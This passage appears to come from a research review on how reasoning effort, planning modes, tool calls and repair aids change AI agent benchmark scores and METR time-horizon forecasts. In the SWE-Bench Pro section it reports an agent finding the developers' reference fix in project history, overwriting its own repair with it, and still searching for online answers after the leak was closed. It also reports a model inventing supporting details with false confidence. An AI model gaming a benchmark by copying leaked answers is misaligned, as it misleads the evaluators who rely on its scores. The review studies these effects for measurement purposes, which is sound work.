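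The study also reports 1,193 cases in which a model finished its answer under both a smaller and a larger token cap but was right only under the smaller one. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute these to "overthinking", where extra tokens derail correct reasoning. This explanation doesn't fit their design, because they set the models to always pick the most likely next token, which should make the output repeatable. A model that finishes an answer in 300 tokens should write the same 300 tokens whether the cap is 512 or 4,096. The changes more likely came from small numerical differences between runs or between the companies that hosted the models. Almost half of the cases involved LLaMA-3 8B on GSM8K, and three companies had hosted that model.

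### Whether to answer at all

On factual questions, more reasoning can change whether a model answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on questions the models had to answer from memory. The researchers instructed most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They varied the amount of reasoning by changing effort settings or thinking budgets or, for some open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning.

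Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, and several made more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose by about 25 percentage points at higher effort. For 95.0% of its new errors, the model had declined to answer at the lower setting. In one example, it first reasoned that an event may have happened in 2005, then invented supporting details, described the date as fairly certain, and gave a wrong answer.

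Grok-3 mini changed in the opposite direction. It made fewer errors at higher effort, but 93.1% of the SimpleQA errors it avoided became refusals rather than correct answers. The same kind of intervention therefore made one model answer more often and another less often, with little change in how much either could recall.

The share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it attempts multiplied by the error rate among its attempts. Suppose a model attempts 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right. At higher effort, it attempts 60 and gets 18 right. Its accuracy rises from 15% to 18%, a slight improvement on an ordinary benchmark, but its wrong answers rise from 15 to 42. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one deducted a point, its score would fall from 0 to −24. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, errors and refusals separately.

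They also explain why reasoning alone helps so little here. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and R its final response. If the model has no outside source of information, then for any question

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The response cannot contain more information about the answer than the model already had. If training taught a model nothing about someone's birthday, it has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date, however long it reasons. This explains why accuracy stays flat, but not why many models attempt more questions.

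The limit no longer applies once a model can look things up. On questions that require finding obscure documents, GPT-5 mini with a search tool raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% as its reasoning increased, and its errors fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, more reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its errors by more than 10 points.

### Answering without written reasoning

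A model that must answer at once has to do all its reasoning internally. Researchers have measured this ability by the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems without written reasoning. Such horizons had been doubling every nine months.

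In 2026, researchers extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and other areas. GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Horizons with and without written reasoning grew at a similar rate until GPT-4. Since then, horizons with written reasoning have grown about twice as fast.

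These experiments come closer to assigning a strategy than any others in this section, because the model cannot write out a plan, work in small steps or go back to check an earlier step. The model still has some freedom, however. Greenblatt had found earlier that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved models' answers, although the repetition added no information. The 3.5-minute horizon therefore also depends on how the evaluator presents the question.

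Turning off reasoning removes much less for agents, because they can still take actions and write text between them. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-luna, another OpenAI model, averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every setting, and cost more than four times as much with reasoning off. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that Kimi K3 wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its replies and tool calls on two benchmarks when they turned its reasoning off. An agent without written reasoning may replace one long deliberation with many small steps.

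An agent can also succeed more often with reasoning off than at low effort. Inkling, an open model, solved 63.6% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks with reasoning off and 18.2% at low effort. At least for agents, then, the "none" setting can lead to a different way of working and is not simply the lowest level of effort.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much reasoning helps Kimi K3 by letting the model write its reasoning, then deleting some or all of it before the model chose its next action. On *SWE-bench Verified*, deleting all of the reasoning lowered the success rate from 89.0% to 73.0%. Deleting only the 41% that another model had marked as repetition or padding left the rate almost unchanged at 89.5%. On a second benchmark, which tests the use of unfamiliar tools, the success rate was 65.0% with all of the reasoning kept, 62.3% with only the marked parts deleted, and 56.0% with all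 of it deleted. Comparing long runs with short ones could not have shown this, because it would not have separated useful reasoning from the rest.

### Why assigning effort does not assign a strategy

An evaluator who raises the effort can change which strategies a model picks as well as how well it carries them out.

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects. In the original version, a project's stored history could contain the reference fix, which is the change the developers eventually made. An agent could therefore solve a task by writing its own fix or by finding the reference fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high effort.

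Sun and colleagues describe one task that GPT-5.6-sol solved at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings. With reasoning off, it wrote a repair from the description and the code in 15 calls, for $0.19. At extra high effort, it wrote a repair the same way, then searched the project's history, found the developers' fix and overwrote its own file with theirs. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs received the same score.

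They then removed the history and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. The table shows how many of the same 44 tasks GPT-5.6-sol solved before and after these changes.

| | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 65.9% | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Leak closed | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

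In the original version, moving from low to extra high effort raised the score by about 16 points. With the leak closed, the two settings scored exactly the same. The simplest explanation is that most of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from looking up the answer more often. But 44 single runs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and some other models still gained from effort after the change. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 54.5% at low effort to 72.7% at its maximum. Closing the leak also sharply lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score with reasoning off, so its dependence on the leak may not have risen steadily with effort.

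The amount of reasoning a model does at a given effort setting also depends on the scaffold. Zeng and colleagues report that Kimi K3 wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one scaffold as in another, on the same tasks and at the same effort setting. Evaluators therefore can't keep the amount of reasoning constant across scaffolds just by using the same effort setting.

Effort can affect both competence and strategy choice, so it is a poor instrument for strategy choice. A better experiment would vary effort and strategy separately. Sun and colleagues did part of this by blocking access to online answers at every effort level, but GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find them on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high. Those attempts used up steps and money, so its score of 59.1% at extra high effort may understate how well it would do if it put all that effort into writing its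 own repair.

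## Experiments that compare chosen and assigned plans, tools and help

Raising the effort setting changes both how an agent works and how much it reasons. To study how the agent works separately from how much it reasons, an experimenter can assign each kind of plan, tool or help in turn and compare the results with what the model picks when it is free to choose. Psychologists use the same design, called the choice/no-choice method. Several studies from 2026 carried out at least half of it.

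### Plans that agents declare

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models to name a planning mode before each task and to write a plan in that mode. The models could pick from four:

- Predefined: write a complete plan and follow it without revision.
- Sequential: carry out one step, look at the result and revise the rest.
- Hierarchical: divide the job into subgoals and hand each one to a separate worker.
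- Search: write several plans, carry out each of them and let a judge pick the best run.

In one condition, the agent received its plan as text and could depart from it. In another, software enforced the declared mode. The researchers also forced the agent to use each mode on every task, so their data include both chosen and assigned modes.

Agents that could depart from their plans often did. A rule-based checker counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in order, whatever else it did in between. The share of plans kept ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps and 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Having more steps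 to miss explains only part of this drop, because an agent that carried out each step 85% of the time would keep 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans.

The exact shares are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as keeping a plan. When two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checker agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that an agent's written plan shows the difficulty it went on to attempt.

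The table gives success rates on the 134 ALFWorld tasks.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, forced | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Predefined, forced | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Hierarchical, forced | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Search, forced | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |
| Mode the model declared, enforced | 72.1% | 66.7% | 56.0% |
| Declared plan given as text only | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |

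DeepSeek beat Gemma by 32 points when each used its best mode, but by only 16 when each used the modes it declared. Search gives a model several attempts, which favors DeepSeek, but DeepSeek still led by 24 points when both models planned hierarchically. Free choice therefore hid a substantial part of the difference in competence. A poor choice could lower DeepSeek's score more than Gemma's, because DeepSeek's success depended much more on the mode.

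Picking a mode at random would have given DeepSeek 73.7% and Qwen 68.1%, slightly more than they scored with the modes they declared. To test whether the models matched modes to tasks, Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's declarations among the tasks, keeping the number of times it declared each mode. Across models and benchmarks, the real declarations scored between 2.5 points lower and 0.9 points higher than the shuffled ones, differences that chance could explain. The models favoured some modes over others, but they showed almost no adaptivity, the psychologists' term for fitting the strategy to the task.

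Gemma's result on WebArena doesn't fit the others. It scored 43.2% with the modes it declared, although its best single mode scored 37.8%. A model that ignores the task when choosing a mode cannot beat its own best mode on average, so Gemma would have to be matching modes to tasks in a way that the shuffling test did not detect. Gemma also beat Qwen, which scored 40.4% with its declared modes, even though Qwen did better with three of the four modes and scored 57.7% to Gemma's 30.6% with search. Taken at face value, this is the reversal described in the invented examples in earlier sections, where the generally more competent model gets the lower score. But Gemma's lead is under 3 points on 204 tasks, and the inconsistency with the shuffling test should be resolved before anyone relies on the result.

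Strategy choice was also easy to change. With reasoning switched on for the declaration of a mode, DeepSeek's score on ALFWorld rose from 65.6% to 81.2% when the researchers added examples of tasks paired with modes to the prompt. They calculated both scores from the same forced runs, so the whole gain came from declaring different modes. Reasoning did not improve the choice. Without examples, DeepSeek scored 72.1% with reasoning off, compared with 65.6% with it on.

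### What an ideal selector would add

Researchers often measure the value of good choices by imagining a selector that picks a successful strategy whenever one exists. For Gemma on ALFWorld, such a selector would score 84.1%, 24 points above Gemma's best single mode. This gap seems to show that different tasks need different plans.

Much of such a gain can be luck. Suppose an experimenter assigns four reasoning strategies to a set of mathematics problems, and each strategy has a 50% chance of solving any given problem. With one run per strategy, at least one of the four succeeds on 94% of problems. The ideal selector would appear to add 44 points, even though the choice of strategy makes no difference.

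Oota and colleagues checked for this by giving a single mode several attempts. On ALFWorld, one attempt with each of the three modes other than search solved 90% of tasks for DeepSeek, 84% for Qwen and 78% for Gemma. Three attempts with hierarchical planning alone solved 96%, 90% and 81%. Trying three different modes was therefore no better than trying hierarchical planning three times. Across ALFWorld, *SWE-bench Verified* and the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web, the ideal selector scored between 2.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher than three attempts with the best mode.

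When free to choose, these models lost performance mainly because they declared weaker modes too often, and much less because they failed to match the mode to the task. An evaluator can measure the first kind of loss with far fewer runs, because it requires only each mode's average success rate.

### Planning one step or the whole job

Another decision is how many steps to plan before acting, which determines how often the agent reconsiders what it is doing. This is different from plan granularity, since each step may still be a single tool call. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) assigned two ways of planning to four models. In one, the model planned one tool call, saw the result and planned the next. In the other, it planned every call in advance and made a new plan only if a call failed. The models had to answer questions by querying databases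 or searching Wikipedia.

In 17 of 20 comparisons, the two versions were within 4 percentage points of each other. Planning one step at a time used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens, because the model had to reread the instructions and tool descriptions at every step. It also had no consistent advantage on questions that needed longer chains of calls, or when the researchers made the tools less tolerant of imprecise requests.

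The three exceptions matter more for comparing models. Qwen3-235B scored 9.8 points higher on the Wikipedia questions when it planned one step at a time than when it planned the whole job first. Gemini-3-Flash scored 15.4 and 17.2 points lower when planning one step at a time on two sets of database questions. On the second set, GraphQ, Gemini scored 74.9% and GPT-5-mini 70.4% when both planned the whole job first, but Gemini scored 57.7% and GPT-5-mini 70.2% when both planned one step at a time. Which model scored higher therefore depended on a setting that a benchmark's designer might choose without much thought.

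Gemini struggled because it repeated itself. When it planned one step at a time on GraphQ, it made the same call with the same arguments more than once on 36% of questions. It never did this when planning ahead. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a complete new plan leads a model to reconsider its approach after a failure.

Gemini did worse with the shorter planning horizon on some tasks, and Qwen did worse with the longer one on others, so neither strategy is harder for every model. The models never chose between them, so the experiment shows how much the choice could matter but not which they would pick. It covers only well-defined questions, and the researchers expect that working one step at a time may still be better for exploratory work.

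### Coarse and fine roadmaps

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of plan granularity itself. The researchers gave models competition mathematics problems with roadmaps, which list intermediate results to reach. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote the roadmaps. For 40 problems, the researchers asked it for one version with three large steps and another with eight to ten small ones. They withheld the last step, which combines the others, and dropped problems where a step gave away the final answer. That left 33 problems, with about two steps in the coarse roadmaps and eight in the fine ones.

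The open model gpt-oss-20b then made eight attempts at each problem with each roadmap. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. By that measure, 28 of the 33 problems had the same outcome with both roadmaps. The model solved 11 problems with the coarse roadmap and 10 with the fine one. Individual attempts succeeded 18.2% of the time with coarse steps and 17.4% with fine ones.

This suggests that step size matters little, but the evidence is weaker than 28 out of 33 sounds. The totals imply that the model solved 8 of those 28 problems with both roadmaps and 20 with neither, and the 20 may have been too hard for step size to make any difference. Of the 13 problems that the model solved at least once, 5 had different outcomes with the two roadmaps. On two of those five, the model succeeded once in eight attempts with one roadmap and never with the other, which could easily be chance.

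The content of a roadmap mattered much more. A small Qwen3 model had at first failed 38 problems from AIME, a high school math competition. With the right roadmap, it solved 17 of them at least once in eight attempts, compared with 5 when it was given a roadmap for a different problem.

Step size does strongly affect another common measure, whether a model can do every step separately. Out of 39 problems, gpt-oss-20b could do every step for 35 with the original roadmaps, which averaged about two steps, but for only 2 with another teacher's roadmaps, which averaged seven. The original steps were also easier, because the researchers had kept only problems whose steps a weaker model could solve. But even with equally easy steps, a test that requires success on every step is harder to pass when a problem is split into more of them.

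A model can also solve every step and still fail the whole problem. The small Qwen3 model solved both steps of one problem in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still got the final answer wrong all eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in six of eight attempts. Depending on the model, between 33% and 48% of the 354 problems in the main set were ones where it solved the steps but not the whole. Removing likely grading errors lowers the range to between 24% and 37%, and some of the remaining roadmaps left out a step the model needed.

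In these tests, gpt-oss-20b neither chose the step size nor wrote the plan. A model that plans for itself might write worse coarse plans than GPT-5.4 did, or might choose large steps only where it can manage them.

### Whether a model knows when it needs a tool

Calling a calculator or a search engine is often easier, in the sense used here, than answering unaided. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark to test whether models recognise when they need a tool. It includes arithmetic, factual questions and working out what code will output, each at three levels of difficulty. A hard task might involve multiplying numbers in the trillions or looking up a fictional event that no model could have learned about in training.

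The researchers first tested six Qwen3 and Llama models without tools. Average accuracy was 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. This assigned baseline shows how a model performs without tools on tasks where it would normally call one, which can't be learned from records of its free choices.

When the models could choose, they made roughly one to two tool calls per task, even on easy tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three-quarters of them unaided. Sun and colleagues call this overuse, but many of the 864 calls Qwen3-1.7B made on the same tasks were probably necessary, because it could solve only 37% of them unaided.

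Unneeded tool calls take time and money but rarely lower a score. Discouraging tool calls can do more harm. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-14B made roughly half as many calls and its accuracy fell by 16.3 points. The models also skipped calls they needed, and for most of them, accuracy fell more per skipped call on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on a model's hidden states, recorded before it wrote anything, to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model would fail unaided and one that it would solve, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Its accuracy was nearly as high within each difficulty level, so it was not just telling easy tasks from hard ones. This suggests that the hidden states contain the information in a form that a trained classifier can use, but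 it does not show that the model itself can use it. The paper's title goes further and says that models "already know" when to call tools.

Acting on the classifier's prediction did help. Without training the models further, the researchers started each response with a sentence saying either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and let the model continue. On average, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The change in accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2.

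### What a stuck agent asks for

When an agent's program fails its tests, the agent can think more, look for information or run the program again to see what goes wrong. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each option helps, then asked models to choose one. It is the most complete comparison of assigned and chosen strategies among these studies.

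They began with programs that had failed and froze each one at the point of failure. They then made eight copies, one for every combination of three kinds of help:

- Computation: one extra call, of up to 2,048 tokens, in which the model diagnoses the problem and plans a repair.
- Information: a specification of what the code must do, including unusual cases. Another model wrote it from the correct solution, without giving the algorithm.
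- Feedback: a report from running the failed program on public tests, with up to five failing inputs and the outputs they should have produced.

In each copy, the model received the assigned help and made one revision under the same instructions and length limit. Hidden tests determined the score. Because all eight copies started from the same failure, differences in task difficulty could not make one kind of help look worse than another.

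The table shows the average share of hidden tests that DeepSeek-V3.2 passed after revising 194 short Python functions.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Computation | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| Information | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Computation and information | 88.4% | 88.9% |

The value of one kind of help depends on what the model already has. A specification adds 12.4 points when DeepSeek has nothing else and 6.1 when it has both a plan and a test report. Lyu and colleagues therefore average over all four combinations of the other two. If v(T) is the score with a set of help T, the value of help X is

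value of X = ¼ × Σ [v(T with X) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over the four sets that do not include X. For DeepSeek, this gives 8.6 points for information, 5.3 for computation and 1.2 for feedback. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value and use it to measure how much each member contributes to a coalition.

Across six models, information added 6.4 to 13.6 points and feedback added 0.7 to 3.3. Computation added 13.1 points for the weakest model, Qwen3-4B, but only 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strong models had less room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain why computation helped them less. On the 24 functions that every model repaired badly without help, information added 12 to 25 points, while computation added about 3 for GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.5, too little to distinguish from zero. Neutral text of the same length as the specification made no difference, so the benefit came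 from the specification's content.

#### Shared failures and a model's own

All these figures come from tests in which every model repairs the same broken programs. The 194 functions were failed first attempts by Qwen3-4B. A second set contained 126 failed repairs to real software projects from *SWE-bench Verified*, all by an agent built on Qwen3-14B. Because no model faces harder programs than the others, any difference between models reflects how well they use the help.

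The drawback is that a small model's failures may not resemble the situations where a strong model gets stuck. Without help, Sonnet 4.5 passed 82% of the hidden tests after one revision. The second panel therefore has a model repair its own failures. This is closer to real use, but it makes models harder to compare because a stronger model fails on harder tasks.

Lyu and colleagues ran the second panel only on DeepSeek-V3.2, using 30 repairs that it had failed as an agent. A specification added 7.9 points, close to the 8.3 it added for DeepSeek on the shared repairs, and feedback had no measurable effect. This panel is a useful check on the main result, but it can't show whether the pattern holds for other models' own failures.

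On the real projects, providing the specification raised scores by 4.8 to 10.3 points. Providing code that a search program retrieved from the same project, the kind of information an ordinary agent can get, did not measurably raise them. Telling the model where the repair should go helped only if it was also told what the repair had to do.

#### What the models chose

The researchers then showed four models the failed programs without any help and asked which one kind of help they wanted, if any. Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sonnet 4.5 asked for feedback in 95% to 100% of cases. GPT-5.6 asked for information on 49% of the short functions, but asked for feedback 71% of the time on the real projects. The paper's summary calls all four frontier models, but its description of the experiment puts Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in a different group.

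The next table shows how many points each kind of help added by itself on the short functions. The last column shows what a model would gain on average by choosing among the three at random.

| | Computation | Information | Feedback | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 16.8 | 17.9 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

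The three models that nearly always asked for feedback gained significantly less than they would have by choosing at random (2.9 to 6.4 points less). GPT-5.6 gained 7.1 points from its own choices, somewhat more than it would have by choosing at random, though the difference could be due to chance. On the real projects, all four models did worse than random choice, but only DeepSeek's shortfall was clearly larger than chance would explain. The preference for feedback remained when the order of the options changed, although it was weaker in some orders.

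The models' choices are defensible. The best option was a specification written from the correct solution, which no agent could obtain in real work. An agent that has learned from real projects that searches turn up little of use, and that tests are reliable and easy to run, would sensibly ask for a test run. Feedback may also be more useful when the agent can revise repeatedly, since it shows when to stop, but this experiment allowed only one revision.

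If we set information aside, the remaining kinds of help are computation and feedback, which any agent can get. Computation helped Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek more than twice as much as feedback did, so their preference for feedback still lowered their scores. But computation also used many more tokens, and feedback gave DeepSeek about four times the benefit per thousand tokens. A model trying to save tokens would have been right to prefer feedback, and we can't tell from the score alone whether a model was saving tokens or misjudging what would help.

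### Choosing experiments for someone else to run

Oota et al. and Lyu et al. scored each model's choices by how well the same model performed with them. An experimenter could instead give every model's choices to one fixed agent to carry out. In AI research, for example, each model could design experiments and draw conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Being better at writing code would then give a model no advantage.

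The separation would be incomplete, because the score would still depend on both how well a model chooses experiments and how well it interprets them. Two models could request the same experiments and score differently because one understood the results better. The score also would not measure how hard the chosen experiments were. A model could do well by requesting safe experiments that usually work, or ambitious ones that often fail but from which it learns a lot.

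### Do more capable models choose harder strategies?

None of these studies shows that they do. To show it, an experimenter would have to test many models on the same tasks and measure how often each strategy succeeds when assigned and how often each model picks it when free to choose. Oota and colleagues took both measurements for three models, and Lyu and colleagues did so for four. That is too few to establish a trend, especially since the models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides capability.

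A few results point toward the conjecture. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek had the highest score in its best mode and also lost the most by choosing for itself, 19.7 points compared with 12.9 for Qwen and 4.0 for Gemma. But a model whose modes differ more in success loses more from the same mix of choices. As a share of the gap between its best and worst modes, DeepSeek lost 54%, Qwen 52% and Gemma 38%, a much smaller difference between models. On *SWE-bench Verified*, however, the weakest of the three lost the most. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that capable reasoning models prefer long creative jobs, and Goel and colleagues found unneeded code on one of two benchmarks. This support is indirect, because neither a longer job nor extra code is necessarily a harder strategy.

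At least as much evidence suggests the opposite. For example, more capable models preferred short versions of tedious jobs, and two strong models favoured simple goals in the potion-brewing game. A third strong model chose goals much as people did, so the strong models in that game had no common tendency. Both studies also measured which job or goal a model picked, not how it approached a fixed task.

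The tool experiment tests more directly whether stronger models choose harder strategies, because answering unaided was usually the harder strategy. Qwen3-32B could solve more tasks without tools than Qwen3-4B (58% against 52%), yet it made more tool calls, 2,404 against 2,118 on the same 2,250 tasks. Capability did not predict the choice of help in any simple way either. Among the models that asked for help with failed programs, the weakest and one of the two strongest both chose feedback almost every time, and the other strong model, GPT-5.6, chose better than either.

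Oota and colleagues plan to release every declaration along with the result of every forced run. Anyone could then calculate how often each model declared the modes that work worst for it, and use Kitagawa's method to split the gaps between models into competence and choice. Running the same procedure on a dozen models that one company released over several years would test the conjecture much better than any evidence described here.

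## Consequences for measuring and forecasting capability

Until someone runs that test, forecasters have to work from published scores, which mix competence and strategy choice in unknown proportions. They often extrapolate from the time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time people need to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. The roughly 230 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to more than 20 hours.

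An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). The formula is the Rasch model with a slope added, where ln h is the AI model's ability and ln t is the task's difficulty. Unlike in the standard Rasch model, the difficulty comes from how long people took to do the task, not from how often models succeed.

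In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.

### Where strategy choice enters

A task's length, t, depends on how long people take, so it stays the same whatever strategy a model uses. METR explains that agents work faster than people partly because they "often can write code in one shot rather than iteratively". In those cases, they follow a coarser plan than the people METR timed. If a model succeeds less often this way than it would by working in stages, its horizon, h, will be shorter. Any change in strategy from one generation of models to the next therefore appears as a change in h or β.

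Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its choice of strategy may explain some of this variation, but free-choice runs can't show how much.

The human times also have a selection problem because METR leaves out failed attempts. According to METR, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but treating a failure after several hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that would increase the measured lengths.

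METR chooses a scaffold for each model by trying it on a small, separate set of tasks. This avoids penalising a model for a scaffold that doesn't suit it, but two models' horizons can then come from different scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original paper and less on the others, and that METR treated the published horizons as lower bounds. METR also checks that each model had enough tokens. The AI Security Institute found that small token budgets can understate the difference between model generations.

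### How much the estimates can move

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, but it also tested how much its analysis methods affect its estimates. The table gives results for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
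| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Counting all the short tasks as solved raises the model's success rate but shortens its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a model became more careful on five-minute tasks, its measured 50% horizon could therefore fall by a quarter. Its 80% horizon would rise, and in METR's test it almost doubled, so publishing both figures helps to reveal the problem.

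To adjust for errors in task lengths, METR added more random error, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It considers the result very uncertain. The drop on private tasks came mainly from a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well, apparently legitimately.

These checks change a single estimate by about a factor of two. That matters less for the long-run trend, because time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, and METR stands by its finding that they have doubled every six or seven months. A shift in strategy that affected every model equally would also hardly change the trend, but one that grew with each generation would.

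### An invented trend

Suppose competence rises by 1 logit with each generation, where a logit is one unit of ln(P/(1 − P)), the scale of the Rasch model. Suppose each generation also chooses harder strategies than the last, which lowers its score by a further 0.6 logits. Measured progress is then 0.4 logits per generation. In the table, competence is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task using the first generation's strategy.

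| Generation | Competence | Cost of strategy | Measured result | Success on a one-hour task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 h |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.9 h |
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 69% | 3.8 h |
| 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 77% | 7.4 h |
| 5, if strategies keep getting harder | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 83% | 14 h |
| 5, if it uses generation 4's strategies | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 90% | 39 h |
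| 5, if it uses generation 1's strategy | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 98% | 786 h |

The horizons are based on an assumed slope of 0.6, close to what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply. At that slope, a gain of x logits multiplies the horizon by exp(x/0.6), so 0.4 logits nearly doubles it and 1 logit multiplies it by 5.3.

After four generations, a forecaster would expect the next horizon to be about 14 hours. If generation 5 keeps generation 4's strategies instead of choosing harder ones, the horizon will be 39 hours. Progress will seem to have sped up by a factor of 2.5, from 0.4 to 1 logit per generation, although competence has risen at the same rate throughout. If later models also keep these strategies, a forecaster who extends the faster rate will predict their scores correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that training methods had begun to improve faster.

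If generation 5 instead goes back to the easiest strategy, its score will jump by 2.8 logits, as much as seven generations of gains at the earlier trend. Later generations can't keep gaining this way, because there is no easier strategy left to adopt.

Forecasters can also mistake better choices for better execution. In an earlier example, a model that always repaired bugs the same way scored 65%, while an equally competent model that matched the repair to the bug scored 85%. The difference is 1.1 logits, nearly three generations of progress at the measured rate. A forecaster who attributed this difference to better execution would expect further gains, but the score can't rise above 85% until the model gets better at carrying out the repairs.

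The first four scores fit several explanations equally well. Competence could be rising by 1 logit per generation while strategies get harder by 0.6, it could be rising by 0.4 with no change in strategy, or it could be constant while models choose better strategies. The 0.6 figure is invented, and the evidence so far doesn't show that more capable models choose harder strategies.

METR's own data is similarly ambiguous. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling every three and a half months, roughly twice as fast as the long-run trend. Competence may have grown faster, or models may have changed how they work. METR also notes that most of its longer tasks lack human completion times, so systematic errors in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

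Forecasts can be very sensitive to acceleration of this kind. According to METR, a well-known model from the AI Futures Project can predict the first fully automated coder as early as 2028 or as late as 2050, depending on how strongly time horizon growth is assumed to accelerate.

### How much a scaffold can change a score

A scaffold can determine part of an agent's strategy. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The first, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third has the model write a complete plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Each model made three attempts per question, with reasoning switched off.

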